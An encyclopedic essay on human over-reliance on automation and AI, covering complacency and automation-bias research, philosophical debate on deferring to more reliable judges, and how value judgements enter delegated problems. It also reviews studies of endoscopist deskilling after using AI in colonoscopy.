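# Over-reliance on AI for global problems such as climate and health, and what it does to human judgement and values

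## What over-reliance on automation is and how it was first measured

Over-reliance on automation means trusting or following a system more than its reliability on the task justifies. Psychologists and engineers first studied it in cockpits and industrial control rooms, where machines did the routine work and people monitored them. Governments, health services and aid agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect disease, forecast the weather and choose who gets help, and some people propose leaving the largest problems, such as climate change, to AI.

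People who work with a system that is usually right may stop checking it, and after some years they may lose the skill to do so. The system's objective may also come to settle value judgements, meaning choices about what matters and how much, which data alone cannot settle. Suppose an aid agency wants to reach the neediest families but can only rank them by predicted spending. Predicted spending is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for need, and somebody has to decide whether it is good enough.

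### The terms

Reliability varies from task to task, so the same level of trust can be right in one place and wrong in another. A forecaster who trusts a rainfall model equally on the plains, where it does well, and in the mountains, where it does badly, over-relies on it only in the mountains. Under-reliance, which psychologists also call algorithm aversion, means rejecting or ignoring a system's output when following it would give better results. A forecaster under-relies on the model by dropping it after one missed storm, although its record on the plains is better than the forecaster's. The philosophers Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx point out in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) that people often discount an algorithm once they have seen it err, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement.

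Over-reliance takes two main forms. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works, as when a nurse checks on a patient less often because the bedside alarm has been reliable. Automation bias is giving a system's output too much weight against other evidence when making a decision. For example, a doctor might accept a computer's reading of a heart trace even though the patient's symptoms clearly point to something else.

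Researchers detect over-reliance on automation through the errors that follow. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a doctor may prescribe two drugs that interact dangerously because the prescribing software shows no alert. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, such as by withdrawing a drug the patient needs because of a mistaken alert. Jovchevski and colleagues recount an early flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of these pilots, 75% shut it down, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist.

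The damage such errors do depends partly on who acts. With AI assistance, the AI gives information or advice and a person decides, as when a forecaster consults a flood model before issuing a warning. With delegation, the system's output takes effect unless someone intervenes, as when a flood model sends the warning to every phone in the valley unless the forecaster cancels it.

Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), writing about health care, contrast decision support with "decision substitution". In practice, the first can become the second without anyone saying so. A vendor may market a tool as support, but if no clinician could assess the factors behind its recommendation in the time available, the clinician who signs it off makes little of the decision. In their example, software that plans hospital discharges may classify a patient as fit to go home for physiotherapy when the patient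 cannot walk on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs, because nobody entered the stairs in the medical record.

The usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a person can understand, question, override or stop a system. Long before modern AI, engineers faced the question of whether a person can do that job after the machine has taken over most of the work.

### Bainbridge's ironies

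Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants with some examples from aircraft. Designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but they can only automate what they know how to automate. The operator is left with the remaining tasks, which usually include taking over when something goes wrong.

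Taking over from an automatic system is hard, and automation makes it harder because skills fade when they aren't used. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. A veteran who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a novice when it fails. This loss of skill is called deskilling. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people recall best what they use often. The automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and Bainbridge worried about their successors, who would never have run a plant by hand. Failing to acquire a skill because a system did the work during training is now called never-skilling. Bainbridge had no measurements of either effect over time, and clinical studies of deskilling have only recently begun to provide some.

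Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have time to do this, and must act on very little information while the process is behaving strangely.

Bainbridge doubted that operators could keep watch reliably, citing vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Having operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An operator who stays alert still faces a deeper problem. They must judge whether the computer's decisions are right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" because the computer was installed to take more factors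 into account, faster and more accurately, than a person can.

This last argument is strong but narrower than it seems, because it concerns checking decisions as the computer makes them. When the outcome becomes known later, as with a weather forecast, people can compare the system's output with what happened without being able to reproduce its calculations. The argument is strongest when the outcome becomes known only after a long delay or never, or when a wrong decision does harm before anyone can check it.

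Bainbridge did not oppose automation, and cited evidence that an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit simulation, although people did better by hand on a single simple task. The paper recommended that operators have some hands-on control in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is unrealistic, and that automatic systems fail obviously instead of hiding a fault until it is out of control. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training, because their operators get almost no practice at work.

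### The monitoring experiment

Bainbridge argued from scattered studies and from observation. A decade later, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a technical report for the US Navy, had already described the main experiment.

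Twenty-four adults worked on a simplified flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Software handled the third task, watching four gauges for malfunctions. When it caught one, a red light came on and the software fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the gauge's drifting pointer and press a key.

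Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block, and each person completed twelve blocks over four sessions. The researchers varied how many malfunctions the software caught and whether that number stayed the same.

| Condition | Malfunctions the software caught per block | Left for the person | Share of those the person detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 | Low throughout |
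| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 | Low throughout; no significant difference from high reliability |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 or 7 | Above 80% after the fourth block |

The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the variable group detected significantly more of the failures in each of the next eleven. For the last twenty minutes, the researchers switched the software off to imitate a catastrophic breakdown. The constant group then improved but still did not catch up with the variable group.

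The software caught an average of 11.5 out of 16 malfunctions in each condition. A person who detected 80% of those it missed would bring the total to about 15. Because the software's average was the same in both conditions, any shortfall in the constant group came from the people.

Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several other explanations. The two groups had been equally good at spotting malfunctions by hand during practice. They also reacted equally fast and did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the variable group had not stayed vigilant by neglecting other work. The researchers told everybody to focus on the two manual tasks, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. Participants had therefore been asked to shift some attention away from the gauges. Those instructions do not by themselves explain why only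 one group stopped noticing failures, since both groups received them.

The researchers were surprised to find no difference between the two constant systems. People supervised software that missed seven malfunctions in sixteen no better than software that missed two, even though the less reliable software gave them little reason to trust it. The researchers drew their explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer: people form a fixed view of a device early on and stop revising it when the device keeps behaving in the same way. That may be right, but with only 24 participants across all the conditions, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the constant systems.

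A second experiment, which Parasuraman and colleagues reported in the journal article, helps identify the cause. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and whether reliability was constant or variable made no difference. This is consistent with Bainbridge's point about the limits of vigilance, because a malfunction occurred about every 38 seconds in the main experiment, whereas the operator of a good industrial system might wait months for one.

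### Attention as the common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias also affects both experts and novices, in teams as well as individually, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

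Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. People with several jobs to do pay less attention to the one an automated system seems to be handling, and because nothing bad usually happens, the habit strengthens. Complacency is when they miss a failure because they aren't watching the gauges, and automation bias is when they follow a wrong recommendation because they have stopped gathering other information. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore treat the two as overlapping phenomena, which also depend on the person, the situation and the design of the system.

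This behaviour is sensible up to a point, because attention is limited and watching a good system as closely as a bad one wastes it. But after a long run of successes, people learn to stop watching the system without learning how often, or in which cases, it fails.

Automation bias also occurs when people are doing a single task, so divided attention cannot fully explain it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias in tasks such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer on scans. People are also poor judges of their own susceptibility. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 trial in which AI made clinicians more accurate overall, but nearly half of the errors they made with its help were associated with misleading AI output. The clinicians the researchers interviewed denied being misled.

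### Weak and strong automation bias

Inattention explains why people follow bad advice without checking anything else, but some people check and follow it anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call these weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system, or its silence, without consulting contrary evidence that is readily available. In the strong form, the person knows of the contrary evidence and still follows the system.

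The paper's example of the weak kind of over-reliance is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. Its example of the strong kind is a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38.

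Those 38 cases do not establish over-reliance by themselves, because anyone who listens to a better-informed adviser will sometimes trade a right answer for a wrong one and still be right more often overall. Comparing them with the 29 improvements suggests that switching did more harm than good, but chance could easily produce a gap of nine cases.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, however confident the person feels. This is their reply to the further objection that strong automation bias hardly exists, because people who doubt their own judgement are rational to defer to a system with a good record. In their example, a loan officer knows that a scoring system was trained on data that included few gig workers, but ignores this specific reason for doubt and accepts its high-risk label for a gig worker because the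 system is usually right.

The paper's best evidence comes from a trust game in which players first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among players who thought this very unlikely, 6% cooperated when they had no advice, and 44% cooperated when they received advice to do so labelled "AI". The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

The distinction matters for responsibility. Jovchevski and colleagues consider weak automation bias in a high-stakes job a form of negligence, because the person could and should have checked but did not. They describe the strong kind as deference, which means treating the system's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because it comes from the system. A doctor who defers in this way can justify the decision only by the system's general record, although the patient was owed reasons specific to the case.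 They consider this more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system, because the person was kept involved to exercise judgement.

Deferring to an automated system can be rational when it reliably and significantly outperforms people at something they cannot verify. If people miss contrary evidence because their workload leaves them no practical way to check it, the failure is not automation bias, and more of the blame falls on whoever set the workload.

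### Automation bias with current AI

Most of this research predates chatbots. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence, with contributions from more than 100 experts, and concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including those for medical diagnosis. The size of this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

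In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI favourably. The effect of effort fits the explanation based on attention, and the effect of attitude fits the one based on misplaced trust, so both seem to contribute.

In another study in their survey, people who wrote with a chatbot's help produced texts that leaned towards the opinions the chatbot suggested, and their own opinions moved the same way. This kind of error is much harder to find than a missed malfunction, because there is no gauge to check an opinion against.

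Bengio and colleagues list possible remedies, such as giving users accurate expectations of a system and periodically testing staff for over-reliance, but say their usefulness depends heavily on context. Researchers have little access to data on how people use AI in practice, and few studies have followed the same users for long. It is therefore hard to tell whether the changes seen so far are a short adjustment to a new tool or a lasting change in how people make decisions.

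## The argument against delegating global problems, and the case for deferring to a better judge

Studies of complacency and automation bias mostly concern small, repeated tasks, such as watching gauges or reading tissue samples. Some critics of AI apply the same worry to much larger decisions. The World Resources Institute (WRI) warns that ill-conceived uses of AI can erode an organisation's ability to reason and to weigh ethical decisions, and that nobody may notice the loss until a shock reveals it. WRI does not oppose AI, and its own researchers use it to collect and clean data on countries' climate plans.

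An earlier criticism was that AI did not work well enough. An article in The Conversation, written before chatbots became common, used the term "AI solutionism" for the belief that machine learning can solve all of humanity's problems if it has enough data. One of its examples was IBM's Watson for Oncology, an adviser on cancer treatment that most of the hospitals trying it gave up. Criticism of that kind loses force as systems improve. The argument from over-reliance does not, because it concerns systems that usually work. It has four premises:

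1. People stop checking systems that usually work.
2. Judgement decays when people do not use it.
3. Global problems contain value judgements, and a system's objective settles them silently.
4. Systems fail in rare cases, which is when checking matters most.

The conclusion is that people should not delegate global problems to AI, and should be wary of AI assistance that could turn into delegation.

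The premises about checking, decay and rare failures depend on one another. People could safely stop checking a system that never failed, or lose a skill they would never need again. The harm comes when a system fails on a case unlike those it learned from, nobody is checking it, and the people who step in are out of practice. The premise about values doesn't depend on the others. Even if a system could predict every consequence of a carbon tax, somebody would have to decide how much a job lost in a mining town counts against a flood avoided abroad before the system could recommend a tax.

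Each premise may hold in one setting and fail in another. Breast screening, chatbot advice for clinicians in Kenya and Pakistan, and experiments on teams of people and AI can show whether people stop checking. Colonoscopy can show whether doctors' skills decay. The choice of who receives cash aid in Togo and Jordan, and proposals to let AI solve climate change, can show whether an objective settles questions of value without anyone noticing. Weather forecasting is a good place to look for rare failures, because record heat is rare by definition and forecasters learn the outcome within days.

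### Why deferring can be rational

If a system judges better than the people who check it, their corrections may do more harm than good. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, attributes a version of this argument to Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and others. They reason that if AI had clearly become better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, insisting on human control would make no sense and might be morally wrong. They draw a parallel with self-driving cars: if accident figures show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people should do much less of the driving.

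Amodei objected to the report. The reply, described in Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), distinguishes an AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug, from one that governs society. Others in the industry expect a broader handover without endorsing it. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Even if it were inevitable, that would not be a reason to defer to AI. The philosophical case for deference rests on reliability and is much older than current AI.

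Hardwig (1985) notes in *Epistemic Dependence* that people believe many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. A layperson can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim. The layperson's reasons bear only on whether the expert has done the necessary inquiry, not on the claim itself. Hardwig argues that believing the claim on this basis is rational even if the layperson could never understand the expert's evidence. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, since each member could check a smaller share of that knowledge.

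Hardwig then draws the stronger conclusion that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. People who insisted on working everything out independently would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. A patient can object to a diagnosis, but only someone with medical training can judge whether the objection is good. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

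Hardwig's argument has limits that matter for AI. It covers only claims for which there is evidence, and it allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. A chain of people trusting one another must also end with someone who has the evidence. When nobody can follow how an AI system reached its answer, the system's track record has to serve as the evidence, so somebody must keep comparing its answers with what happened.

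The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked when people should let an authority's judgement replace their own. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, quotes Raz's "normal justification thesis". Roughly, an authority is legitimate for people if following its directives would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than if they tried to follow those reasons directly. Its directive then replaces their own assessment rather than being weighed alongside it.

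Linda Zagzebski extended this account from action to belief in a 2012 book. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book, Baril writes that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities in this sense. On that view, a reliable AI system can be an authority too.

The evidence that formulas often judge at least as well as professionals goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as who would succeed in training or break parole, and in all but one the statistical method equalled or beat the experts. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the two methods as ways of combining the same data. A clinician thinks the data over informally and perhaps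 discusses them with colleagues, while a mechanical method applies a fixed procedure such as an equation.

Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, it did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally, which still favours mechanical prediction where it is cheaper.

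These studies compare ways of predicting an outcome that somebody has already chosen, so they do not test whether people or formulas are better at choosing the outcome. Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. An equation may give a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore that prediction.

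### When a less accurate checker helps

Suppose a system and a person answer the same yes-or-no questions. The system is right 90% of the time and the person 80%. Their errors are independent, so a question that one gets wrong is no harder than usual for the other. Out of 100 questions, on average:

- both are right on 72 (0.9 × 0.8);
- only the system is right on 18 (0.9 × 0.2);
- only the person is right on 8 (0.1 × 0.8);
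- both are wrong on 2 (0.1 × 0.2).

The person and the system disagree on 26 questions, and the system is right on 18 of those, or 69%. A person who always overrides the system gets 80 questions right, and one who always defers gets 90. Tossing a coin over each disagreement gives 85 on average. Raz made the same point about an investor whose adviser is right more often than they are. If the investor sometimes follows their own view instead, their error rate will fall between their own and the adviser's, so they would do better to follow the adviser every time.

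That conclusion assumes the investor has no idea which of the adviser's recommendations are bad. A checker who could spot every error the system made would get 98 questions right. A real checker will miss some errors and override some right answers. If the checker fixes a share *h* of the system's 8 correctable errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the 18 answers that only the system got right, the gain over always deferring is 8*h* − 18*f* questions. Checking therefore helps only if, when the two disagree, the checker is more than 2.25 times as likely to override a wrong answer from the system as a right one.

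A checker who fixes half of those errors and wrongly overrides one in ten of the right answers gains 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 questions, for a total of 92.2. The table shows how this gain changes when the person and the system make the same mistakes, or when the person's own judgement weakens. In every row, the system is right on 90 questions and the checker handles disagreements exactly as well as before.

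| Situation | Only the person is right | Only the system is right | Total with a perfect checker | Total with this checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 8 | 18 | 98 | 92.2 |
| Both are wrong on 6 questions instead of 2 | 4 | 14 | 94 | 90.6 |
| The person is wrong whenever the system is | 0 | 10 | 90 | 89.0 |
| The person forms a view on only a quarter of the questions | 2 | 4.5 | 92 | 90.6 |
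| The person's own accuracy falls from 80% to 65% | 6.5 | 31.5 | 96.5 | 90.1 |

The person's and the system's errors overlap when the same thing makes a case hard for both, such as a tumour being faint on a scan. They also overlap when the person sees the system's answer first and reasons towards it. People who become complacent form their own view less often, and if they lose skill, the views they do form are worse. Deskilling removes almost all of the gain here, because the person now disagrees with the system on 38 questions and is usually the one who is mistaken. Deferring every time would then lose almost no accuracy. Over-reliance can therefore become reasonable by eroding the person's own judgement, and few people would see a reason to rebuild the skill.

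The averages also don't show where the errors fall. If most of the system's errors come in unusual cases, a person who can recognise those cases can much more easily tell its bad answers from its good ones. The premise about rare failures is therefore a reason to keep a skilled checker as well as to fear losing one.

Keren adds that people deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If the person and the system with independent errors gave an answer only when they agreed, they would answer 74 questions and get 72 right, or 97%. Wrong answers would drop from 10 to 2, but 26 questions would go unanswered. A clinic can do something like this by ordering another test whenever the doctor and the system disagree. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town before a hurricane cannot wait for agreement, because failing to decide has the same effect as deciding not to evacuate.

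Keren also argues that outperforming a person is not enough reason to believe a source, since it can be better than a confused layperson and still be wrong most of the time. This is a good reason not to believe such a source but a weaker reason not to act on its advice, because people who must act can only choose among the sources they have.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects letting an AI system's output replace a person's own reasons. A user may assume that the system has already considered everything they know, and the system shows no hesitation that might warn them otherwise. Lange recommends deferring by default to a system that has proved more reliable, with four exceptions:

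- the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last exception covers the broken leg, and the first covers many rare cases. Lange argues that the approach also protects expertise, because users must stay active enough to notice when an exception applies. This is a sound rule for what people should do, but Lange has no data showing that trying to follow it preserves their skills. In the gauge experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, telling people to supervise the software was not enough to keep them checking it.

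### Why values are different

The 90% in the example makes sense only if each question has a right answer that someone eventually learns. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that public policy problems often don't meet these conditions. They called such problems "wicked", in contrast to "tame" problems such as solving an equation. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Someone who describes poverty as a lack of skills will tend to propose training, while someone who blames a weak regional economy will look for investment. Solutions are better or worse, not true or false, and people with different interests judge them differently. No final test shows whether a solution worked, because its consequences continue for decades.

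An AI system that recommends policies needs an objective, and whoever writes it has to choose one formulation of the problem. In climate policy, they must also choose how much a harm in the next century counts today, which economists express as a discount rate. But few global problems are entirely wicked. Predicting tomorrow's temperature in Delhi is a tame problem, and a good forecast helps with the wicked problem of what the city owes people who work outdoors in that heat, although it doesn't solve it.

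Value judgements also enter questions that look purely factual. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, they need far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

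A single accuracy figure hides this choice. Imagine two flood-warning systems that are each right on 90 stormy days out of 100. One misses one flood and raises nine false alarms, while the other misses nine floods and raises one false alarm. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed flood does and how much a needless evacuation costs. Forecasters can use the cost-loss rule to decide when to act, but someone must supply the costs. Raz's advice to follow the better adviser every time assumes, as Keren notes, that both kinds of mistake matter equally.

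The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists could avoid these judgements by reporting probabilities and leaving others to act on them. This advice is useful for AI, because a system that gives a 30% chance of flooding leaves more of the decision to the mayor than one that announces "no flood". But reporting probabilities cannot remove values entirely, as Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which examined research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists looking at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. A scientist who counts borderline slides as tumours risks overregulation, and one who counts them as healthy risks harm to the public. That choice becomes part of the data before anyone calculates a probability. People who label doubtful examples to train an AI system face the same choice.

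A defender of delegation could answer that a wise enough system should settle the values as well. Philosophers have debated a similar question about deferring to other people. In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath observed that taking someone's word on an ordinary matter of fact seems normal, but believing that eating meat is wrong purely because someone said so seems strange. If there are moral facts, and some people know them better than others, it is not obvious why the second case should seem strange.

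In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that a reliable friend can give someone the knowledge that eating meat is wrong, but not an understanding of why. Without that understanding, she argues, a person cannot explain the view to others or work out what follows in a new case, and does not act for the reasons that make the action right. In a related objection to Zagzebski, Baril argues that working out one's own moral and religious beliefs may be part of living well.

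David Enoch's reply in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) is hard to dismiss. He argues that someone who refuses to consult a more reliable moral judge about a decision that puts others at risk makes them bear that risk for the sake of his or her own understanding. A minister setting rules for sharing scarce vaccines should care more about getting the rules right than about working them out alone.

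Enoch's argument requires people to have reason to think the judge is more reliable than they are, which is difficult to establish for AI. Forecasters can check a weather model against the weather, but people would have to check a system's moral judgements using their own moral judgement, which the system is supposed to improve on. They can test the system for consistency, factual mistakes and how well it anticipates objections. If it did well on all of these, its judgements would be worth considering, but this would still be much weaker evidence of reliability than a record of being right 90% of the time.

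In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz further limits the normal justification thesis with an independence condition: authority is legitimate only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Drug doses clearly meet this condition, but the choice of a government arguably does not. Amodei appears to accept something similar. Mills quotes him as expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions, and Castro reports his view that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency.

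Delegating value judgements may also leave people worse at making them. Shannon Vallor argued in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that moral judgement is a skill people develop by practising it in situations that demand it. Weapons that choose their own targets and robots that care for the elderly could deprive people of that practice. Vallor thought technology could also strengthen moral skills, depending on how people design and use it. The argument is plausible, but Vallor did not measure any decline, and doing so would be hard without agreed right answers to score people against.

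### Human institutions hide their values too

Rudner, Rittel and Webber were writing about people. Long before anyone could delegate questions of value to AI, planners and scientists were settling them without saying so. A transport department that counts the minutes drivers save but ignores the noise residents hear has made a value judgement, possibly without discussing it. Institutions also often judge matters of fact badly, as the comparisons with simple formulas show. An official may be unable to explain how they weighed competing considerations, whereas critics can at least read and dispute a written objective.

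This reply defeats any version of the argument that compares AI with an ideal committee. The useful comparison is with the institution a system would replace, and the system may be better or worse. A published formula for allocating aid may be more open than a local official's discretion, while a commercial model with a secret objective may be less open than both. A hundred officials make different mistakes, and comparing their decisions can expose some of them, but a single system used in a hundred offices repeats the same choice everywhere. People can also appeal against an official's decision or vote out the government responsible. With an AI system, they have similar recourse only if somebody has built in a way to appeal and kept the power to change the objective.

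Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that people would keep that power. They argue that economies and states have served human interests because they needed human participation. As AI replaces people in work and decision-making, that need weakens, and those who resist using AI lose out to competitors. This can happen without any system malfunctioning or seeking power, so more accurate AI would not prevent it. Their forecast is based on incentives, and its weakest point is the assumption that governments and voters would fail to coordinate against a loss they could see coming. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies profiting from the change would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

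## Colonoscopy with AI in Poland, Japan and the United States

Most professions don't measure performance in a way that would show whether people lose judgement once they start working with AI, but colonoscopy is an exception. An endoscopist, a specialist doctor, guides a flexible camera through the large bowel and removes growths that could turn into cancer, mainly adenomas. Many hospitals track each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds adenomas in 30 out of 100 patients has a rate of 30%, regardless of how many each of those patients had.

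Patients whose doctors have higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* describes Dutch research with ten years of follow-up, in which high-quality examinations still protected patients more than four years later. The rate is still a proxy, because doctors can raise it by finding tiny adenomas that would never have become dangerous.

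Detection software analyses the video while the doctor works and draws a box on the screen around anything that resembles a polyp, the general name for such a growth. Some systems also make a sound. Doctors usually switch the software on while withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel lining, and they decide whether each box marks something worth removing. The software helps with only one part of the job, since it cannot mark an adenoma that the camera never shows.

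In most randomised trials, doctors find more adenomas when they use AI. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) cautions that the gain is clearest for very small polyps, and that doctors using AI also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. Results outside research hospitals have been less consistent. ReachMD describes a trial with 914 patients in German private practices in which AI produced no significant gain.

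### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to doctors' detection rates when AI software is off. Their paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), covers 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. From late 2021, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

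In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after it arrived, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined on days without it (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

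But the study had no control group of similar centres without AI, so any other change that winter could have lowered the rate. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each inspection took, and in more than a third of cases they did not know why the patient had come.

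Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest at the start, in one case from 39.7% to 27.6%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months, with or without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

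The results with AI are a further reason for caution. Pooled results from 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, suggest that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Yet with AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients (186 of 734), below their earlier rate without it. The study cannot show whether their unaided performance had dropped too far for the software to make up the loss, or whether something else, such as a healthier group of patients, had lowered detection in every examination. Comparing 25.3% with the 22.4% found without AI in the same months avoids this problem, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size in samples this small.

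Budzyń and colleagues conclude that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. In many of them, the same doctors examined some patients with AI and others without. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, part of its apparent benefit comes from their poorer performance in the comparison group. Someone who saw only the second period in Poland would conclude that AI had raised detection by about 3 percentage points, although the rate with AI was about 3 points lower than before doctors had the software.

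Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on. Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably did not forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. If they were paying less attention instead, the decline would be closer to the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues measured than to the fading skills that Bainbridge described, and there would be some reason to hope that the doctors could recover quickly.

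### Results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any effect remains after the software is removed. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The study counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which doctors can record without waiting for a laboratory. Its rates are therefore not directly comparable with the Polish ones, but the changes within each row of the table are informative.

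| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After it was turned off, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting point, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days during the period when their unaided performance was measured.

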